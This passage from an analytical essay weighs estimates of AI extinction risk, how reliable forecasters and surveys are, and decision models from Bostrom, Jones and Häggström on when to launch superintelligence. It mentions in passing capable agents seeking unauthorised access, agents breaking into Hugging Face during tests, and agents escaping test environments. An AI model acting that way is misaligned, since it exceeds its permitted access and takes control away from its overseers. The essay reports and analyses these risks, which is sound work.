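Each of the three warnings was that a particular kind of product would soon lead to a particular kind of harm, and so far they have been poor predictions. The older theory that capable agents would seek unauthorised access was more accurate, as events in the summer of 2026 showed. A theory can be right about what AI tends to do even when its supporters misjudge how soon this will hurt anyone.

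### When a heeded warning looks false

Some warnings seem false because people acted on them. In the 1990s programmers realised that many computers stored years as two digits and might fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent billions on repairs, the day passed quietly, and many people came to see the millennium bug as a needless panic. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the European Environment Agency considered it as a possible false alarm for later study. But we would expect a quiet New Year whether the programmers had fixed the problem or there had never been one.

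The experience of people who did not act on a warning can show whether the predicted harm was prevented or was never going to happen. The American government vaccinated only 40 million of 200 million people against swine flu in 1976, and no epidemic struck the other 160 million, so the vaccine can't explain why the disease did not spread. The millennium bug is a harder case. Countries that had prepared much less than the United States also had few failures, which suggests that some of the money spent on preparation was wasted. But many of those countries relied less on computers, and they benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

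By this test, OpenAI's caution does not explain why GPT-2 did so little harm, because the full model soon became available to everyone. Caution probably explains only a little about the 2024 elections. American regulators banned cloned voices in automated calls soon after the New Hampshire incident, but anyone could still make a deepfake.

A global catastrophe would leave no comparison group, because everybody lives in the same world. If companies add safeguards and no catastrophe happens, some people will credit the safeguards and others will say the danger was imaginary. A long period without a catastrophe would not show which of them was right.

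### What the forecasters were asked

Expert opinion, the other source of evidence, varies enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two researchers with experience at leading companies. Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. We can't average these figures, because they cover different outcomes, time periods and conditions.

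Participants in a larger study all answer the same questions, but the questions differ between studies. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results were published in 2023, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The Irish Times reported that 89 superforecasters and other experts in one study put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%. In the tournament, that was the superforecasters' estimate, while AI specialists put the chance at about 3%.

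The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. For *Roots of Disagreement* (2024), it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them discuss the question for weeks. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other.

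The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful and how much time people would have to adapt.

Two studies asked about smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study, in which they saw one another's reasons between rounds and could revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel about AI killing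 more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period.

| Who answered, and when | Harm they were asked about | Period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI specialists about 3% |
| *Roots of Disagreement*, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | By 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, worried group 20% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
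| Delphi panel, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | For example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Five years | 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progresses slowly, 10% if rapidly |

Several of these studies have produced a figure of about 10%, but they don't all estimate the same harm. Saeri and colleagues' panel counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that without threatening a large share of humanity. Their result therefore doesn't support Hubinger's figure of 10% for extinction. According to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger says that the risk from today's models is low, so his forecast is about systems that do not exist yet.

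The estimates in the two studies from 2026 are also hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Together, these answers imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 21.5% by about the same time for just one type of risk, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. Some of the gap may come from the panel's wider definition, which included damage to democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues also reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the institute reported medians.

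### Small changes in the question

Researchers' answers in these surveys depend on how the question is worded, which suggests that they don't have a settled probability in mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the previous AI Impacts survey, in which different people were given different versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way the first could come about, so it can't be more probable.

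The discrepancy was even larger when the 2024 survey asked about timing. Researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later. The two questions are not identical, but it is hard to see what work would still need people between those dates.

Survey answers also depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same extinction question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with the researchers' 5% in 2023. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. The AI Impacts survey might have a milder form of this problem, because only about 10% of the people contacted replied. It probably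 also included too few staff from the leading companies, which publish less research than they used to.

Errors can also arise when people report the results. A discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, notes a correction to the panel's report. The experts had predicted that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, but the original report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Similarly, expecting 23% of a jury to vote guilty is different from thinking there is a 23% chance that the defendant committed the crime.

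The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Attitudes may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In December 2024, 34% had preferred slower progress and the same share had preferred faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference may not all be due to researchers changing their minds. The surveys are good evidence that concern is common among researchers, but much weaker evidence that the chance of extinction is 10%, or even between 5% and 20%.

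### Are the numbers fit for use?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters cannot estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do, because AI has never caused an extinction and nothing similar enough has happened to stand in for one. They also have no theory of AI comparable to the laws of motion, which astronomers use to calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people are presenting as measurement. They add that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that those people can reasonably reject.

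Superforecasters' good record on ordinary questions is little reason to trust their estimates of very small probabilities, because it hardly tests them. A common scoring method penalises forecasters by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there are 100 separate dangers, each with a true probability of one in 10,000. One forecaster gives that figure for each, and another gives 1%, which is a hundred times too high. There is a 99% chance that none of the dangers will happen. If none does, the second forecaster's average penalty will be 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost nobody would notice that she had done worse.

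The test can also fail to detect estimates that are too low. If the true probability of each danger were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them happened, and a forecaster who had put each at one in 10,000 would look right. So this argument is no reason to prefer the lower estimates.

Forecasters can test their views on short-term questions, and the superforecasters did badly on one of these. In the 2022 tournament, they gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached it in July of that year. One error does not discredit them, but it matters here because low estimates of extinction risk often depend on AI progressing slowly. *Roots of Disagreement* found that near-term evidence would not bring its participants much closer to agreement. They looked for questions that would be answered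 by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two groups.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a stronger conclusion from the disagreement, writing in a passage quoted by The Irish Times that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". She is right that the spread is evidence of ignorance. If some experts say 99% and others say practically zero, many of them must be badly wrong, and outsiders have no reliable way to tell which. She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that is also a forecast, and the disagreement among experts is not a good enough reason to believe it.

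Véliz also objects that people produce the future instead of discovering it. A forecast of what AI will do is partly a forecast of what companies and governments will decide. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure given without specifying those decisions. It doesn't apply to a forecast of what will happen if nobody regulates AI or slows it down, such as Williams's.

Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and Andreessen asks what would refute the prophets of doom. Hubinger's 10% forecast is hard to refute, but so are a forecast of 0.1% and a 10% chance of rain tomorrow. Researchers can, however, test the reasoning behind a forecast, such as whether more capable agents break out of their test environments more often.

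### Unknown does not mean low

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for assuming that nothing will go wrong because the numbers are unreliable. He is replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, and that we should therefore go ahead with it.

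Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. We would not know what would happen, but nobody would take that as a reason to relax. He considers three ways to defend Cowen. The first is that inventions have never killed everyone, so the risk from a new one must be very low. But someone could answer that whenever a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier kind of human, the earlier kind has died out. The first comparison suggests a risk of about 0% and the second about 100%, so we need an argument about which fits AI better.

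The number of possible futures depends on how finely we describe them, so the second defence, that extinction is just one of a hundred, does not show that extinction is unlikely. The aliens may want to study us, trade with us or convert us to one of fifty religions, and listing the religions separately does not make the aliens less likely to kill us. The last defence is that we should treat the risk as zero until somebody proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when some people did not worry about the new coronavirus because there was no evidence that it spread between humans.

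Cowen has a better argument than any of these. He points out that it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how it would hold together, so the longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they become. A disaster can be described in one sentence, while the thousands of small adjustments that might prevent it are tedious to describe and hard to predict. This is a fair reason to lower an estimate that someone reached by imagining disasters, but not to lower it to zero. It also applies less to dangers that researchers have already seen in a milder form.

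Alexander goes too far in the other direction when he says that, under total uncertainty, you should give a statement a probability of 50%. Suppose you know nothing about a box except that it contains one ball. If you give 50% to the ball being red, you should on the same grounds give 50% to blue and 50% to green, which adds up to 150%. Deep uncertainty does not justify 50% any more than it justifies zero. Alexander's own figure of 33% for extinction comes from his judgement about AI, not from the rule. Similarly, International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to make modern AI possible, as saying both that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10% seems not unreasonable.

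If no number is defensible, an opponent of AI cannot cite a survey median as a measured risk, and Huang cannot cite zero. The claim that the risk is negligible also needs support, which the low estimates don't provide. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about one in 20,000 a year. By the estimate discussed earlier, the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes together is probably less than roughly a quarter of that. Someone who believes the danger is too small to matter must therefore disagree with the superforecasters too.

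Comparisons between risk estimates may be more trustworthy than the estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of people by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Both figures could be far too high or far too low, but optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it gives governments and the public less time to adapt.

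A company that wants to continue developing AI can't dismiss the extinction forecast as guesswork, because its own assurance that the risk is acceptable would be guesswork too. But the guesswork doesn't show that the company must stop, either. People can sometimes decide without an exact probability, as when a family insures its house without knowing the chance of a fire. With AI, they can ask how high the chance of catastrophe would have to be to outweigh the expected benefits, and whether anyone can credibly say that the real chance is lower.

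## Can expected benefits outweigh a chance of catastrophe?

Most people would refuse a 10% risk of death in return for £1,000, but many would accept it in an operation to remove a tumour that would otherwise kill them. How much risk is reasonable depends on what you face if you don't take it. Whether a chance of catastrophe from AI is worth accepting therefore depends partly on how people would fare without superintelligence.

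### A dying patient

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that everyone alive today will die if superintelligence is never built. Bostrom's earlier work did much to spread the fear that AI could destroy humanity, so the paper shocked some of his admirers. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without a bypass operation, a man with advanced heart disease can expect to live a few more months. His chance of dying on any one day is small, but it accumulates. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health.

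Opponents of AI often compare developing it to Russian roulette, in which anyone who refuses to play is unharmed. Bostrom objects that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligence, a reply to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that shared human goals might cure the diseases and reverse the ageing.

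That is true of everyone now alive, but eight billion people dying over many decades, while their children and grandchildren carry on, is different from extinction, where they all die at once and nobody comes after them. Bostrom deliberately leaves out this difference by adopting a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He postpones the impersonal view, which also counts the lives that a choice would create or prevent.

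Häggström offers a comparison less favorable to AI development, in which a taxi driver sees a drawbridge starting to rise and offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and no sane passenger would agree. Häggström admits that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. Anyone who chooses between the taxi and the operation has already assumed how large the benefits are, since they are small in the first comparison and enormous in the second. Bostrom's models are useful because they put numbers on these assumptions, so that other people can change them.

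### Now or never

In his simplest model, the only choices are to launch a superintelligence at once or never to launch one. He treats launching, which means putting the system to use, as a single event to keep the arithmetic manageable.

Without a superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk for ever would live for another 1,400 years on average. After a failed launch, everyone dies immediately. If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

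(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be one third, because a two-thirds chance of 60 years has the same expected value as 40 years for certain. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without a superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. If life became twice as good after the launch (q₁ = 2q₀), the limit would rise from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case, and from 97.1% to 98.6% in the 1,400-year case.

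Life could also become worse. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic points out that a superintelligence might obey a few powerful people and leave everyone else in servitude. Sixty years at half the present quality are worth only 30 good years, so in that case no risk would be worth taking. In the 1,400-year case, the highest acceptable risk would barely change, to 94%, because that life would still be worth 700 good years.

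The 97% figure marks only the point at which two life expectancies are equal, not a risk that Bostrom is willing to run. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A gamble can raise your life expectancy and still be a bad one. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if they won and killed them immediately if they lost, even if winning also gave them an extra year.

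In a footnote, he allows readers to treat the risk as the share of humanity they should expect to die at the launch. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would also break even. Almost anyone would call that an atrocity. A defender can fairly reply that sending some people to their deaths is different from everyone running the same risk together, but then something besides life expectancy matters, and the model counts only life expectancy. In one way the shared gamble is even worse, because if it fails there are no survivors to start again.

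### How long to wait

People could also launch AI later. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but some people who might have benefited die in the meantime. Similarly, a heart patient who waits for a better surgeon risks having a heart attack before the operation.

A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model shows how this trade works. Suppose that you have a yearly risk m of dying from ordinary causes, and that the launch would fail with probability p, which falls at a rate k each year. Waiting a little longer hurts you if you die during the wait and the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of m × (1 − p) per year of waiting. It saves you if the launch would have failed before the wait but succeeds after it, which has a probability of k × p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the second number is larger, which is until

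p = m / (m + k)

Suppose the risk of failure starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 20% a year. With Bostrom's figure of 2.5% for ordinary deaths, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 11%, after about 7.5 years. His full formula also counts the years people live before the launch and the chance that they die of something else after it, but it gives nearly the same answer, 7.7 years.

The table shows some of the waiting times in his paper.

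| Yearly fall in the risk of failure | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | About 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

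(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31, but this looks like a slip, because Bostrom's formula gives about 31.)

Waits are short when safety research goes fast, because it soon removes most of the risk. They can also be short when it goes slowly, because waiting then reduces the risk so little. In the top row, safety research is making no progress and a launch would kill everyone with a probability of 95%. Launching today is still the best choice in this model, though you would probably conclude that nobody should launch, because you will die anyway and a 5% chance of living 1,400 years is worth more than 40 years.

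The model also uses too high a death rate. If 170,000 people die each day out of eight billion, the yearly death rate is about 0.8%, not 2.5%. The figures differ because most people alive today are fairly young and will die several decades from now, whereas Bostrom spreads the risk of death evenly over time. At 0.8%, the 7.5-year wait in the simplified model becomes about 13 years, or slightly less because today's population is getting older. So even if only existing people count, his method supports a longer wait than his figures imply.

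People's interests also conflict in ways that an average hides. On the same assumptions about safety, the best launch date would be about two years away for a frail person with a 10% chance of dying each year, but nearly twenty years away for a healthy forty-year-old whose yearly risk is around 0.2%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. He adds that giving extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many moral philosophers think we should, is a reason to hurry.

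Bostrom thinks that putting the young first, on the grounds that people who have reached seventy have had a full life, seems right only because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which successful medicine would remove. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

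### Whose deaths count

On an impersonal view, an individual's death before the launch is still a loss, but human extinction is so much worse that it dominates the calculation. So m becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity. Suppose this is 0.1%. If the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls at 20% a year, people should wait until it is down to 0.5%. That takes about 23 years instead of 7.5, only because the two calculations differ in whose deaths they count.

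The next table compares four launch dates under the simplified model. It keeps Bostrom's 2.5% for individual deaths and assumes that a successful launch ends the other threats to humanity.

| Launch date | Risk that the launch kills everyone | Chance that a person alive today reaches a successful launch | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 7.5 years | 11% | 74% | 88% |
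| In 11 years | 6% | 72% | 93% |
| In 23 years | 0.5% | 56% | 97% |

Launching now is the worst choice on both views. Waiting 11 years instead of 7.5 lowers the chances of people alive today by about two percentage points and raises humanity's by about five, so even a modest concern for future generations justifies the longer wait. Waiting 23 years is harder to defend. It raises humanity's chances by about four more points, but about one in six people alive today would miss a cure they would have received with a launch in 11 years.

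The 0.1% is only an illustration, and a larger figure would favour an earlier launch. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares the dangers using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural causes together, and about 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war and climate change. The paper's rough guess is that a year's delay would cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point. If so, the delay would remove hundreds of times more risk than those other dangers add over the same year.

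The best impersonal argument for speed is that a well-behaved superintelligence might be able to protect against dangers from other new technologies. Synthetic biology, for example, might one day let a small group of people cause an extinction. On the same guess about safety research, speeding up AI would make sense if such dangers added more than about one percentage point of risk a year. Neither side of that comparison rests on measurements, but people who disagree about speed can use it to see what they need to find out.

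### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Bostrom adds three refinements to his timing model. He first applies a discount of 3% a year, for people who care less about years in the distant future. He then assumes that life would be twice as good after a successful launch. Finally, he treats each extra year as worth a little less than the one before, so ten more years matter more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above.

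| What the model includes | Risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year | Risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years |
| A 3% yearly discount | Wait 29.1 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after success | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years |
| Extra years gradually lose value | Wait 4.4 years | Wait 8.4 years |

If safety research makes good progress, the model's answer is fairly stable: wait between about seven and eleven years before launching. If progress is slow, the answer swings between launching now and waiting three decades, depending on how we value years that nobody has ever lived. The model is therefore least reliable when progress is slow, which is the situation pessimists think we are in.

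Discounting future years at 3% a year also lowers the highest risk worth taking, when the choice is now or never, from 97% to 44%. At that rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years that people expect without a superintelligence are worth about 18. We may doubt that people should care less about their own future simply because it is distant, but the 97% figure holds only if people care as much about a year in the fourth millennium as about next year.

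Bostrom assumes only mild caution about risk. At the level he uses, which comes from health economics research, a person who did not discount the future would accept a 40% chance of dying today in return for doubling her remaining years. Most people would probably refuse at a much lower risk. If we assume she is more cautious, the risk she should accept is smaller.

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build a superintelligence from any pause before people put it to full use. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Progress might be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fairly rapid for about a year, and much slower after that. He therefore favours an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing for some months or a few years.

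This advice assumes that developers can safely contain a dangerous system before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during tests, and a superintelligence would presumably be harder to contain. If building the system is itself dangerous, rushing to build it brings much of the risk forward, and a pause before release comes too late to avoid that risk. It is also unclear how much people would learn during a pause, whether early or late.

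### Wealth or survival

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against greater wealth. He imagines a society that can use AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off. In his main example, AI makes people 10% richer every year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

At the start, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of losing it is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% that AI adds, so people should continue developing AI. As they become richer, another 10% matters less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

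How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, they should use AI for 40 years, by which time they will be about 55 times as rich and will have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If a 10% increase in consumption does only half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, people should stop after four or five years, when they will be less than 60% richer and will have run a risk of about 4%. Neither assumption is unusual, but the first justifies a risk about eight times as large.

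Bostrom notes that Jones's model can justify a much larger risk if AI also lowers mortality. Extra money is worth less to people the more they have, partly because they have limited time to enjoy it. Extra years of life give them more time, so the value of those years falls much more slowly. Those years are also the same kind of thing that extinction takes away. Someone who defends AI mainly by promising economic growth therefore can't cite a figure such as 97% for the acceptable risk, because that figure comes entirely from the promise of longer life.

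### Eight thousand deaths and the Faust parameter

Companies decide about one model at a time. In August 2025, Häggström considered OpenAI's upcoming decision on whether to release GPT-5. If the release had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 8,000 people die of ordinary causes every 68 minutes. If releasing GPT-5 brought the end of disease and ageing forward by a little more than an hour, the expected deaths prevented would roughly equal the 8,000 expected deaths from the release. This comparison makes the risk look less outrageous than Häggström suggests, but a defender of the release would need some reason to think that it, and not just AI research in general, brings those cures closer. If the release mostly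 helps people write emails and code, the defender would need another justification for the expected deaths.

Häggström also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2023 suggestion that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction we would accept in order to go on developing AI. (Faust is the scholar in German legend who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge.) Aaronson put his own at 2%. He reasoned that many other things could destroy humanity, and that AI might save us from them.

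Whether a 2% risk is reasonable depends on the alternative. If other dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year, they add up to a 2% risk in about twenty years. Accepting 2% from AI would then be reasonable if AI removed those dangers and we would otherwise have to live with them for much longer than twenty years. It would not be reasonable if a few more years of research could make AI safer still. In the earlier example, where the launch risk fell at 20% a year, someone who cared about humanity's survival would have waited until it reached 0.5%. She would have launched at about 2% only if the risk had been falling at 5% a year.

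Häggström refuses to say what risk of catastrophe he would accept, except that it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is well over 10%. He says developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model.

He also warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from other companies. The chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98³⁵, or 49%, so a catastrophe would by then be more likely than not, even though each release met the standard. To keep the total risk to 2%, each of the 35 releases would have to carry a risk of no more than about one in 1,700.

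This calculation treats the releases as independent, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose the 2% is the chance that all language models share a fatal flaw that the next release would reveal. If that release went well, it would rule out the flaw, so the total risk would stay at 2% however many models followed. The real risks probably overlap only in part, so Häggström's point still holds in a weaker form. A limit on the total risk has to cover all companies and all releases, so no company can show that it is within the limit by considering only its next product.

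### What people want

None of these calculations takes into account what people say they want. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people care about more than their own well-being. If you asked an average person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 she would accept to live to 1,000, he thinks she would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would wonder what was wrong with you. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but it fits Bostrom's own remark that people would turn down the coin toss.

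Jan Kulveit makes a related criticism in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, noting that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that many want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit adds that in real surgery the patient's wishes matter, whereas Bostrom's analysis is written for a planner who decides for the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient can still make the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs may help her do so. Häggström accuses Bostrom of ignoring a separate question, whether anyone may expose people to the risk without their consent.

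Bostrom also suggests that people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out, because someone who wants her grandchildren to grow up has a reason to wait and someone who wants to save her parents has a reason to hurry. This works for relatives who are already alive, but many people also care about grandchildren they don't have yet. That concern tips the balance towards waiting, since everyone's parents have already been born and so add no further reason to hurry.

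How much people care about later generations is uncertain. Some participants in the discussion pointed out that governments plan the storage of nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Others replied that governments spend far more on the living and leave large debts to their successors, and that people are having fewer children. One cited a psychological study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people who are asked about human extinction in a straightforward way don't regard it as uniquely bad, though they may still think it very bad. If the simplified model is roughly right, even a small concern for future generations is enough reason to prefer a later launch.

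A more basic objection is that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. If people in the Middle Ages had risked humanity's survival for a small chance of their own immortality, they might have raised their life expectancy, but we would probably not exist. Most of us are glad they didn't, and it is hard to see why our generation should have a right to take that gamble if theirs didn't.

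Bostrom replies that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated truth, and that philosophers can make progress by examining the parts separately. This is a normal way to do philosophy, and his earlier papers did the same with the impersonal view. But anyone who uses the waiting times to defend a real launch has to consider the impersonal view too, and Häggström fears that executives in a hurry will not do so.

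### Very long lives and very small chances

The objection that this benefit is too speculative to count has little effect on the arithmetic, even though no one has ever lived for 1,400 years or reversed ageing in a human being. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and a 90% chance of adding nothing to the 40 they have. Their life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking would be 77%. If the chance of 1,400 years were only 1%, the limit would still be 25%.

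A better objection is that superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agrees that this would change his conclusions. He says that if we became confident that ordinary medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay launching superintelligence for 50 years, since most of us could expect to survive the wait. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Critics in the discussion complained that he tests dozens of assumptions about AI safety but treats the main alternative to his plan as a side issue. They have a point, because much of the urgency in his argument comes from the assumption that people now alive have no other way to live much longer.

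The 1% example should also make us suspicious of the method, because a small chance of an enormous benefit determines the result. A small chance of an enormous loss can do the same. In an earlier paper, Bostrom estimated that 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in future. If extinction would prevent those lives, the expected loss from Häggström's one-in-a-million risk is 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. Bostrom's larger estimates include people who might live in other galaxies or as computer programs. Häggström points out that with some of those estimates, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives an expected loss of trillions of lives. He thinks crossing a street may have a higher chance than that of setting off a global catastrophe, because a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. Taking such figures literally would therefore rule out even ordinary activities like crossing a street.

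Philosophers connect this problem with Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is enough reason to believe in God. But anyone can promise a prize large enough to outweigh its low probability. If a stranger promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return for your wallet, maximizing expected value seems to require handing it over, unless you are almost perfectly certain that he is lying.

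One solution is to ignore any probability below some limit, but a company could then divide a dangerous project into steps that each fall below it, as Häggström warned. Ignoring small probabilities is also unwise in ordinary life. Wearing a seat belt is sensible even though the chance of a fatal crash on a single car journey is well under one in a million. However, we know roughly how often people die in crashes, and nobody knows the chance that a particular chatbot will end the world. An unsupported guess of one in a million could just as well be one in a billion, so multiplying it by a huge number of lives tells us very little. Häggström himself says he wouldn't condemn a one-in-a-million risk solely because of the 8,000 expected deaths.

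These doubts don't help a defender of AI much, because most of the forecasts in this debate are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths, without counting anyone not yet born. People buy insurance and refuse operations because of risks of that size. The doubts apply more strongly to the expected benefits of AI. Someone who thinks the interests of 10¹⁶ hypothetical people are no reason to stop AI development should be just as reluctant to justify it by a 1% chance of living for 1,400 years.

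## Is it better to wait until more is known?

Nobody has a well-supported estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A company waiting for better evidence could either continue development until somebody shows that its next system is dangerous, or pause until somebody shows that it is safe. Choosing between these policies means deciding who should have to prove what, and whether the missing evidence is likely to emerge in time.

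### Two precautionary principles

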